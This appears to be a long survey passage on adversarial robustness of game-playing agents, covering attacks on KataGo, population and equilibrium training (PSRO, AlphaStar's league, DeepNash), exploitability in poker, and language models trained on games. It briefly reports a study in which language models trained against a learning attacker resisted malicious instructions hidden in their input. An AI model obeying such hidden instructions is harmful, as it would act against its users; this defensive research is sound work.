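Researchers still sometimes test a defence only against a fixed attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a convolutional network with the hybrid mentioned by Tseng and colleagues, which adds transformer layers. They started 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and had the original cyclic adversary play on. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the hybrid lost 24%. They did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, although KataGo's May 2023 network had also learned to beat the original adversary and then lost to a retrained one.

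Defences may be harder to design for games with more than two parties. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) tested attacks that work through neutral agents, including in the video game StarCraft II. Simple retraining did not protect the victims well. An existing defence, PATROL, was effective when one victim faced one adversary in a zero-sum game and the defender had prior knowledge, but its theory does not cover games with more parties.

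In cooperative games, an adversary that earns reward when its partner scores badly can refuse to cooperate, and training against it teaches nothing useful. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a training method that prevents this self-sabotage. It reports that agents trained this way cope better with varied partners, and that the method also finds real weaknesses in already trained agents.

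The most encouraging recent result comes from outside games. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that language models trained against an attacker that learned alongside them became steadily more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in their input, including in tests held out from training.

The newest Go network targeted in a published attack is KataGo's May 2024 network, which was of the smaller of the two types KataGo was then releasing. No published attack appears to have targeted KataGo's larger networks, including a much larger one that began producing self-play games in April 2026, or the transformers that followed.

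## Training against populations and towards equilibrium

In the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, each victim trained against one adversary at a time, and all the adversaries descended from a single ancestor. Other researchers have trained agents against whole populations of opponents, or changed the learning rule so that self-play converges to an equilibrium. No attacker could exploit an exact equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game.

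### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a remedy for the losses they had measured in laser tag. Their method, policy-space response oracles, builds up a set of policies for each player. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, and they used deep reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. The method has five steps:

1. Give each player one policy, which chooses its moves at random.
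2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy is a single move. Compute a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in the set.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. In every training game, draw the opponent from the other player's mixture and keep it frozen.
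5. Add the new policies to the sets, play the missing combinations, and return to step 3.

The method leaves open how to compute the mixture in step 3. Several older methods are special cases that differ only in this choice:

| Method | Opponents of the new policy |
|---|---|
| Self-play in its simplest form | The most recent frozen policy |
| Independent reinforcement learning | The other player's current policy, which is still learning |
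| Fictitious play | All earlier policies, equally often |
| Double oracle | An equilibrium mixture of the policies in the table |

Rock-paper-scissors shows how double oracle works. The game is symmetric, so both players can share one set of policies. Suppose the first policy in the set always plays rock.

| Pass | Policies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average winnings |
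|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

On the third pass, no response wins anything on average, so the procedure has found the exact equilibrium. Simple self-play would follow scissors with rock and restart the cycle, and fictitious play would approach the equilibrium only gradually.

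The example is also a worst case for the method. The mixture was as exploitable on the second pass as on the first, and the procedure had to add every move in the game before it succeeded. Adding every move would be infeasible in Go, although Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many games need only a small share of the possible strategies. The procedure also depends on reinforcement learning to find the best response. If training misses a winning line, the mixture will look safe in the table.

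An equilibrium mixture may also give many policies a probability of zero. A new policy then never plays against them and learns nothing about the positions they lead to. To prevent this, Lanctot and colleagues give every policy in the set a minimum probability.

### Results in laser tag and poker

Training one policy after another is slow, partly because each new policy has to relearn the basics. The researchers therefore built a parallel version with a fixed number of levels that train at the same time. The bottom level plays at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below. They tested it with ten levels in the games where they had measured joint policy correlation. Each cell gives the result for independent reinforcement learning, then for the parallel version:

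| Game | Score with own partner | Score with strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 → 28.20 | 20.03 → 26.63 | 34.2% → 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 → 27.00 | 9.06 → 23.45 | 62.5% → 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 → 18.72 | 5.71 → 15.90 | 71.7% → 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 → 139.70 | 146.89 → 138.74 | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 → 90.15 | 106.32 → 91.49 | 2.2% → below 0 |

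(The 8.2% is the published figure, but the averages beside it work out to 13.1%.)

On the largest map, the score with strangers nearly tripled, while the score with the agent's own partner fell by only 7%. The loss therefore shrank mostly because the agent played better with strangers. On the same map, training with five levels left a loss of 15.6%, almost as good as with ten, while three levels left a loss of 24.6%.

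In pathfinding, where separately trained agents already worked well together, the method lowered the score by 17% with the agent's own partner and by 14% with unfamiliar partners. This may be because the tested player was the whole mixture, which sometimes uses a weak policy from a low level. Neither agent scores in pathfinding until both have arrived, so one slow player lowers the score for both.

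The team also tried the method in Leduc poker, the miniature game in which researchers can compute exploitability exactly. Exploitability fell faster with policy-space response oracles and the parallel version than with neural fictitious self-play, the two-network approximation of fictitious play. It then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. But the newer methods won more from fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their agents had learned to recognise and punish weak play, which kept them somewhat further from equilibrium.

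### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population of game agents is the league that DeepMind built for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the league to practising with friends, where a good partner does not have to beat everyone as long as they expose the learner's mistakes.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of twelve learning agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, train to beat all opponents. Three main exploiters train against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters train against the whole league to find strategies that beat all its members. The league regularly adds frozen copies of all these agents as new opponents. Exploiters often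 restart from a network that imitates human players, which encourages them to find a different weakness.

The main agents choose half of their opponents by a rule that favours difficult ones. The probability of agent A meeting a frozen opponent B is proportional to

(1 − probability that A beats B)^k

where a larger k concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose that k is 1 and that A beats three opponents in 100%, 80% and 20% of games. A then never plays the first, plays the second in 20% of these games and plays the third in 80%. Ordinary fictitious play would give each a third. The difference matters most for a rare exploit. The league eventually contained almost 900 players, so with equal shares a single dangerous opponent would appear in about 0.1% of games.

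In smaller experiments, league members that trained only against current copies had an Elo rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of those that also met difficult past opponents. But they forgot more, as their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the mixed method. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

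After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that because it played from anonymous accounts, opponents could not study it, so these games do not directly measure how well it would resist repeated attempts to exploit it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, could still spot some of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) later improved the exploiters by giving each one a specific goal, and reports that they are much better at finding weaknesses.

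### How much protection a population buys

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a simpler population against adversarial policies. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against up to 80 opponents that differed only in their random seeds. Training alternated between the protagonist and the opponents, and each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist. The researchers then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it.

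In a zero-sum version of laser tag, where a tagged player loses a point, agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. Adversaries needed almost twice as long to beat an agent trained against a population of 80 opponents, but the defender had to train 81 agents instead of one. Adversaries that kept training still beat this agent on average, whereas those attacking self-play agents did worse on average if they trained for longer, apparently because their training was unstable. The larger population therefore delayed the first successful attack but did not protect better against an attacker that kept training.

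A much smaller population was enough in Simple Push, a game with two landmarks. One player knows which is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Adversaries could beat agents trained by self-play only after the researchers added a channel for messages that had no effect on the game, which an ideal player would ignore. Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and adding more made no clear difference.

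Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows rather than how many positions it has. They also argue that the extra training can be worthwhile when a developer can limit the number of games an attacker plays. Developers cannot set that limit for a program like KataGo, which anyone can download.

Zihan Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes a less encouraging comparison that first appeared at a conference in 2024. The researchers trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II with five methods, picked the highest-rated agents from each, and froze them. They then trained an exploiter with PPO against each one until it stopped improving. The table gives the results for agents that play on the left and right of the screen:

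| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning, one player updating more slowly | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's left-hand agent was rated 600 points higher than the independently trained one, but the exploiter won about as often against both. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and timing a low kick well.

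This experiment only partly tests the population methods, because it attacked single policies, while the theory behind fictitious play and double oracle concerns the mixture of policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the final mixture is unexploitable even though each of its three policies loses every round to the right reply. A developer who releases only the highest-rated member of a population gives up that protection. The study also measured how often the exploiter eventually won rather than how much training it needed, so the league may have increased the training an attack needs without preventing attacks.

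### Regret minimisation in poker

Poker researchers, by contrast, have mostly computed an equilibrium from the rules of the game. Their main method since 2007 has been counterfactual regret minimisation. A player's regret for a move is how much more they would have earned by making it instead.

Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a rule called regret matching, the player then chooses each move with probability proportional to its total positive regret, so paper one third of the time and scissors two thirds. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game keep using this rule, the averages of their policies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, even if their latest policies keep changing.

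Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the same idea to every decision in a game with many moves. It weights the regret at each decision point by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player tried to reach it. The method can therefore improve each decision separately while the whole policy moves towards equilibrium.

In 2015, the program Cepheus used this approach to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the solution took more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The limit game has about 10^14 decision points, while the no-limit version, where players choose their bet sizes, can have more than 10^160.

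The leading no-limit programs of the time therefore solved a simplified game. They grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, and matched each real situation to the nearest simplified one. Lisý and Bowling wanted to know how exploitable the resulting policies were in the full game. Since they could not compute a true best response, they wrote a simple attacker called local best response, which repeats two steps:

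1. After each action by the program, work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. This requires asking the program how it would play every hand in the same situation.
2. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that after the program's reply neither player bets any more.

As with the adversaries in Go, the attacker's average winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

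The attacker beat four strong programs by between 3.3 and 5.1 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so all four programs would have done better against a worst-case opponent by always folding. In the 2016 computer poker competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three programs. One of the four was a version of Slumbot, which Fan and Farina used as a test opponent in 2026. Slumbot had beaten Act1, another of the four, in the competition, but it lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

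Lisý and Bowling traced most of the problem to grouping hands together, since the attacker could win heavily without unusual bets. They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes, so it came close to an equilibrium of that restricted game rather than the full one. The attacker lost to it when limited to the same sizes, but won 2.4 big blinds per hand when it could choose from 56 options.

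The lower bound also depended heavily on how the attacker played. Against one program, the attacker won 0.6 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start and 5.1 when it waited until the last two betting rounds to bet.

### DeepNash and regularised self-play

The board game Stratego is harder still for these methods. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which gives about 10^66 possible starting positions per player, and the game tree has about 10^535 nodes. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) notes that minimising an agent's exploitability is impractical in such a game, because the agent would have to estimate a best response repeatedly during training. The paper's agent, DeepNash, instead learns by self-play with a modified reward that stops it from cycling.

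The method keeps a reference policy for each player. During training, a player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and its opponent receives the same amount. For player 1, the modified reward is

reward − η log(π₁(a₁) / ref₁(a₁)) + η log(π₂(a₂) / ref₂(a₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, ref₁ and ref₂ are the reference policies, a₁ and a₂ are the chosen actions, and η sets the strength of the pull. The method then repeats three steps:

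1. Modify the rewards using the current reference policies.
2. Train both players until their policies stop changing, which the penalty guarantees in theory.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both players show a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Ordinary learning circles around this point, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. With the penalty, training settles at a point where

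π(a) is proportional to ref(a) × exp(Q(a) / η)

and Q(a) is the average reward for action a against the other player's policy. The researchers start from references that almost always show heads, with η = 0.2, and give the result of the first round. The later rows follow from the formula:

| Round | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
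| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

DeepNash applies these steps with a neural network and no look-ahead search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert players on the online platform Gravon and placed third there. It also won the overwhelming majority of its games against each existing Stratego program it played.

These results show that DeepNash is a strong player, but not how close it is to equilibrium. The convergence proof covers an idealised version that reaches the exact resting point in every round, while the real agent approximates that point with a network and a limited number of games.

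*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) later used the same method to train an agent called Solly on reduced versions of Liar's Poker, a game small enough to test the agent more thoroughly. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns either raising a bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands or challenging the bid. In the main version, three players hold three digits each.

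The researchers saved copies of Solly during training and trained a new opponent against each. In the three-player game, the opponent trained against an early copy earned about 1.0 units per round, while those trained against later copies earned only about 0.25. The maximum is 2, earned by a player who wins every round with a successful bid. Solly became harder to exploit as training went on, but it could still be exploited.

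A trained opponent also beat Solly in the two-player game, where theory guarantees an equilibrium. Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands and lost about 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3 units. Against expert human players, Solly won 48% of 100 hands, which is consistent with an even match.

### What equilibrium does not settle

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn at least the value of the game. With three players, this guarantee can fail even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays 1 to each of them. Otherwise, nobody pays.

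If all three choose at random, each earns 0 on average, and none can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them switch to always showing heads, the player who still chooses at random will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of 1 per round. The two do not need to plan this, because agents from the same training run might both have learned to always show heads.

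Another equilibrium is for all three players to always show heads, and another is for all three to always show tails. A player who learned the tails equilibrium will lose 2 every round against two players who learned the heads one. The same problem arises in cooperative games such as the corridor example.

Computing an equilibrium also becomes harder with more players. Dewey and colleagues note that the method behind DeepNash has no convergence guarantee for more than two players, and that an equilibrium policy might not win if the other players are not playing the same equilibrium. They therefore relied mainly on games against people. In three-player games against two experts, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not show that it was better than the experts.

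### Exploiting weak opponents without becoming exploitable

Even in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy can win less than another policy would against a predictable opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move equally often only breaks even on average against a player who chooses rock half the time. Always playing paper would win more against that player, but it is easy to exploit, and the opponent might change or might never have been as predictable as it seemed.

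A restricted Nash response is a compromise between the two. The agent forms a model m of the opponent and assumes that, with probability p, the opponent follows the model. The rest of the time, the opponent may do whatever hurts the agent most. The agent chooses its policy π to maximise

p × v(π, m) + (1 − p) × worst-case return of π

If p is 0, this gives an equilibrium policy, and if p is 1, it gives a best response to the model. For the rock-heavy player, the solution changes at two values of p:

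| Probability p | Agent's policy | Winnings against the rock-heavy player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The policy in the middle row earns two thirds of the possible winnings with one third of the risk. This tradeoff can be much better in games with more decisions. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, studied a Leduc poker opponent that made small errors in many situations. With p = 0.5, the restricted response won 46% as much as a full best response and was 6% as exploitable.

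An agent can also learn to exploit opponents from experience, without solving for a response. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent against both a league of its own earlier copies and a set of deliberately flawed players. The agent's network takes the previous hands against the current opponent as input. In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the flawed players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. It did similarly well against flawed players it had not trained against.

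Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent loses nothing against equilibrium opponents. This is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because an equilibrium opponent does not try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks moves uniformly at random. The flawed players also never changed their strategy, so the test did not include an opponent who pretends to be weak and then exploits the agent's response.

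Li and Huang designed their agent to limit this danger. It starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions until it has statistical evidence of a deviation. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates that response's exact exploitability and rejects it if the result exceeds a limit set by the user. A mistaken model of the opponent may therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it cannot raise the expected loss above the limit.

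Across 24 flawed opponents in Leduc poker, this agent eventually earned 6.2 times as much as one that waited for firm proof that exploitation was profitable and then switched to it completely. A policy that chose at random for each hand between the equilibrium and a full best response to the same model had an exploitability 13.6 times the limit. The safety check requires an exact best response to every candidate policy, so in this form it works only in games small enough to search completely.

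## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on games

Most of the agents described so far started with no knowledge of their game. A large language model has already been trained on text about games and many other subjects, so it might cope with situations that a narrower agent has never met. But it may still fail to use a rule it has been given. In the Exploding Kittens league, Ananda Kumar gave two language models written instructions that included the strongest move in the game, passing an attack back with two extra turns. The models, which had not trained on the game, used the move in 0.6% and 3.7% of their attacks, compared with 31.9% for the trained agents.

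Since 2025, several groups have trained language models directly on games. They usually do this mainly to improve general reasoning, so they test the models more often on new games and mathematics problems than against opponents that try to exploit them.

### How the training works

At each turn, the game program sends the model a description of the position. The model writes its reasoning and ends with a move. When the game ends, the result becomes the reward for everything the model wrote, including the reasoning. Training then changes the model's weights to make what it wrote in games it won more likely and what it wrote in games it lost less likely.

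The opponent can be a copy of the model or a fixed program. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used one model for both players and told it in each prompt which seat it had. It trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. Since one seat is often better than the other, the method keeps a running average b of past results for each game and seat, and reinforces a game's text in proportion to

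advantage = R − b

where R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose the model averages 0.4 when it moves first in tic-tac-toe and −0.4 when it moves second. A draw then counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

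### Self-play compared with a fixed expert

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the choice of opponent matters. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, and held out a larger, related game for each as a test: Connect Four, Leduc poker and Simple Hanabi. They trained some models on a single game and others on all three. The reward came mainly from the games, but an invalid move also brought a 10-point penalty and ended the game.

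The test opponents were search programs in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and equilibrium policies in the two poker games. In Hanabi, the model played with a copy of itself, so those scores do not measure how well it would play with an unfamiliar partner. The scores run from 0, the worst result the researchers observed, to 100, the best possible in theory.

Self-play improved results in the held-out games. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on all three training games went from 7.3 to 53.9 in Leduc poker, from 10.5 to 21.6 in Connect Four and from 4.6 to 37.3 in Simple Hanabi.

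The researchers then replaced the copy with a fixed expert. In tic-tac-toe this was a search program that ran 100 simulations, and in Kuhn poker it was the exact equilibrium policy. Where a cell has two numbers, they are the scores for moving first and second:

| Test game | Trained on tic-tac-toe: self-play | Trained on tic-tac-toe: fixed expert | Trained on Kuhn poker: self-play | Trained on Kuhn poker: fixed expert |
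|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.30 / 32.10 | 88.00 / 41.95 | 69.85 / 25.50 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 63.15 / 28.84 | 79.04 / 22.49 | 76.19 / 15.64 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.93 | 44.98 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 20.35 / 5.65 | 27.60 / 12.70 | 0 / 0 |
| Leduc poker | 58.36 / 27.65 | 47.38 / 35.55 | 63.94 / 62.10 | 0 / 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.75 | 12.22 | 29.35 | 0 |

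The model trained against the tic-tac-toe program improved at tic-tac-toe by about 13 points when moving first and 10 when moving second. Its training opponent was also one of the two test opponents, so part of this gain may be specific to that program. It did worse than the self-play model in Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. This resembles how smaller agents overfit to a fixed bot.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models trained against a fixed expert fail to generalise, but the poker results don't fully support this. The model trained against the tic-tac-toe program did worse than the self-play model when moving first in poker and better when moving second. Averaged over both seats, the program-trained model was ahead in Kuhn poker, at 46.0 to 38.8, and almost level in Leduc poker, at 41.5 to 43.0.

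The model trained against the Kuhn poker expert failed far more thoroughly, scoring zero in every other game. Even in Kuhn poker, it did slightly worse than the self-play model. The researchers call this "strategic mode collapse". Zeros in games as different as Connect Four and Hanabi might also mean that the model could no longer write valid moves for any game except Kuhn poker, which would be a more basic failure than poor strategy.

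An equilibrium policy may also be a poor training opponent because many mistakes lose nothing against it. In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and gets a jack, queen or king, and there is at most one bet of one chip. In equilibrium, the second player calls a bet a third of the time when holding a queen. A player who always folds the queen to a bet loses nothing extra against an equilibrium opponent, because calling and folding have the same average result. But a first player who notices this habit and bluffs with every jack can turn an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand into a gain of 1/9. Training against the equilibrium policy does not reward the model for correcting the habit, and testing against that policy does not reveal it.

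All these differences are uncertain, because scores may vary a good deal from one training run to another. A model trained on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker together scored only 24.5 in Mini Hanabi, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the lack of cooperative games in its training. But the models trained on just one of those games scored 50.5 and 45.0, and they had not trained on a cooperative game either.

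The learning rule also had a large effect. The researchers trained a model on the same three games with SPIRAL's seat-by-seat correction instead of MARSHAL's method, which assigns credit to each turn separately. The two models scored similarly in the competitive training games, tic-tac-toe (48.4 with SPIRAL's correction and 53.1 with MARSHAL's method) and Kuhn poker (42.1 and 40.1). But in Leduc poker, which neither had seen, the model trained with SPIRAL's correction scored 6.1 and the one trained with MARSHAL's method scored 54.6.

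### From games to reasoning tasks

Liu and colleagues report that training on three small games improved results on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7%. The gains were much smaller for models with more prior training, at 2.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

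To find out what carried over, the researchers had another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, probably because few mathematics problems require it.

According to *Stratagem* (2026), rewarding only wins and losses does not single out the reasoning that is useful outside the game. A model that wins with a rule of thumb about kings and queens gets the same reward as one that wins by listing the cases and computing expected values. Stratagem's training method gives extra weight to games with the second kind of reasoning, and the paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

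A more practical limit of small games such as tic-tac-toe is that more matches end in draws as a model improves, and the model learns nothing from a reward that is always the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *GameSmith* that the share of draws in SPIRAL's three games rose from around 10% at the start of self-play to between 25% and 31% at the end. They therefore had language models write 26 new games, checked the code automatically, and varied the rules, board sizes and notation to produce hundreds of versions.

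Their model first imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself, and then trained by self-play. Its average on 13 reasoning tests changed as follows:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| The same, then self-play | 62.5% |
| Imitating solutions to problems that are not games | 60.8% |
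| Imitating play in the GameSmith games | 62.5% |
| The same, then self-play | 64.9% |
| Imitating the GameSmith moves without the reasoning | 28.8% |

Imitation accounts for 17.0 points of GameSmith's improvement and self-play for only 2.4. Ordinary reasoning problems worked nearly as well as games, and for one of the four models, Mistral-Nemo, they worked better. Copying moves alone pulled the average far below the starting model's (last row), although scores rose on three of the 13 tests. The model had learned to answer without reasoning first. So most of what transferred seems to be the larger model's written reasoning rather than strategy that the smaller model discovered by playing for reward.

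### New games and new opponents

Better scores on mathematics problems don't show that a model can handle an unfamiliar opponent. Even winning more often in new games may show only that the model has learned to take part, not that its strategy has improved. Liu and colleagues tested their models in three new games (Snake, Pig Dice, and Truth and Deception) against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which none of the self-play models had met in training. The starting model won 19% of these games on average, and the model trained on all three SPIRAL games won 72%. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 66% without this training. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, the starting model won 0.2% of games, the SPIRAL model 99.8% and the instruction-tuned model 97.6%. Ordinary instruction tuning could therefore have produced most of the improvement over the starting model.

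Results from the same game show that testing against a single opponent can hide large differences in skill. Liu and colleagues also trained three specialists, each on one game. All three won between 97.6% and 98.8% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini. When they played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games, while the negotiation specialist, which had won 98.6% against Gemini, won only 1.1%. Gemini was evidently too weak at Pig Dice for results against it to separate good players from bad ones.

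The researchers also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model. The win rate against this opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which they interpret as a sign that the model was exploiting it instead of continuing to learn. However, the win rate could have risen in the same way if the model was getting better at the games. Models trained against fixed opponents eventually stopped improving on other tests while the self-play models kept improving, which is better evidence for the researchers' interpretation.

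Li and colleagues tested their models on 54 game versions that they had left out of training. Against the fixed model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the GameSmith model won 42.5% of best-of-three series and the model trained on SPIRAL's three games won 33.5%. Both lost more series than they won. The GameSmith model had practised other versions of the same games, so the test games were more familiar to it. The other model forfeited a quarter of its board games by choosing an occupied square or writing too much, so some of its losses had little to do with strategy. The GameSmith model already led 39.7% to 26.7% before self-play.

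### Agents that learn by taking notes

A language model can also adapt to an opponent without changing its weights. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains two team contests in Minecraft. In Mushroom War, each team harvests mushrooms, clears slime blocks that stop the mushrooms from regrowing, and can sabotage the other team. In Dash & Dine, teams gather ingredients and cook, but only three types of food can earn points. Both contests have two players per team and two-minute rounds.

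The researchers' own agent, TactiCrafter, keeps three texts: a plan of at most six lines, a diagram of cause and effect in the game, and a description of the opponent's apparent tactics. After each round, the language model updates these texts based on what happened, and they become part of its instructions for the next round. Schipper and colleagues report that the agent learned from repeated games against itself and adapted to its opponents.

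All of this learning is in the agent's notes and prompts. Notes about one opponent can be as misleading against another as habits that a network learned from a single partner. But a person can read the notes, and deleting them restores the original agent. An adversarial policy usually faces a victim that doesn't change, whereas TactiCrafter would keep changing for as long as it revised its notes. Its built-in opponents follow fixed scripts, and none of them trained to exploit it.

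### The same game presented differently

The other sense of context-invariance concerns how a game is presented. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six general-purpose language models to evaluate chess positions, then altered the positions in ways that should not affect the answer. They gave the models no chess training, and five of the six answered without a reasoning phase. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

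In one test, Hu and colleagues rotated chess positions without pawns by 180 degrees. Pawns are the only pieces whose direction of movement depends on their colour, so rotating a position without them doesn't change its value, except through castling rights in some of the pairs. The chess engine Stockfish gave the two versions nearly equal scores. The researchers counted a model as consistent on a pair if its two scores differed by no more than the value of three pawns, a generous margin. Even so, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

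Many of these failures came from misreading the position. Together, the six models gave no score to 1,367 rotated positions, and they declared 1,324 of these illegal. The most common reason they gave was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. The positions were written in a compact code that lists the pieces row by row, and rotation changes that code much more than a left-right reflection does. Reflected positions caused far less trouble, and three of the models were consistent on 71% to 76% of the pairs. When a plain-language list of the pieces replaced the code, the models were consistent on 54.2% to 97.4% of positions.

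These results show that a model's evaluation can depend heavily on notation, but the models had not been trained on the task. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe positions, then tested them. The models were rewarded for choosing the best move according to an exhaustive search, not for winning games, so they had no opponent to overfit to.

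The best model chose an optimal move in 73% of positions described in words. When the researchers drew the same boards with text characters, accuracy fell to 44%. Replacing X and O with other symbols reduced accuracy less, and making both changes brought the models close to their accuracy before training.

The results for rotated and reflected boards were more mixed. The researchers trained one version of the model without the test boards or any rotated or reflected copies of them. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 74% when such copies could appear in training, so the model could handle new boards about as well as familiar ones. But when given two views of the same board, it picked corresponding moves only 57% of the time. Some of this inconsistency is harmless, because a position can have several equally good moves.

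Nagar and Tan also looked for game concepts in the model's internal activity. A simple classifier using this activity identified whose turn it was perfectly, both before and after training. It was much worse at identifying situations such as a forced win or a threat that the player must block. Training improved the model's moves but not the classifier's score on these situations, which was 0.686 before and 0.684 after, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The largest of the three models had 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

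To address sensitivity to presentation, GameSmith's training uses a randomly chosen notation for every self-play game, which may change the marks, the coordinates or the orientation of the board without changing the game. Li and colleagues estimated how much the model's results varied between notations of the same game, using a measure that would be zero for perfectly consistent play. The estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.50 in the first 30 training steps and then stopped falling. It comes from small batches of games, so its exact size is uncertain, but it suggests that practice with varied notation helps and that the model was still far from consistent across notations.

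### Opponents trained to beat the model

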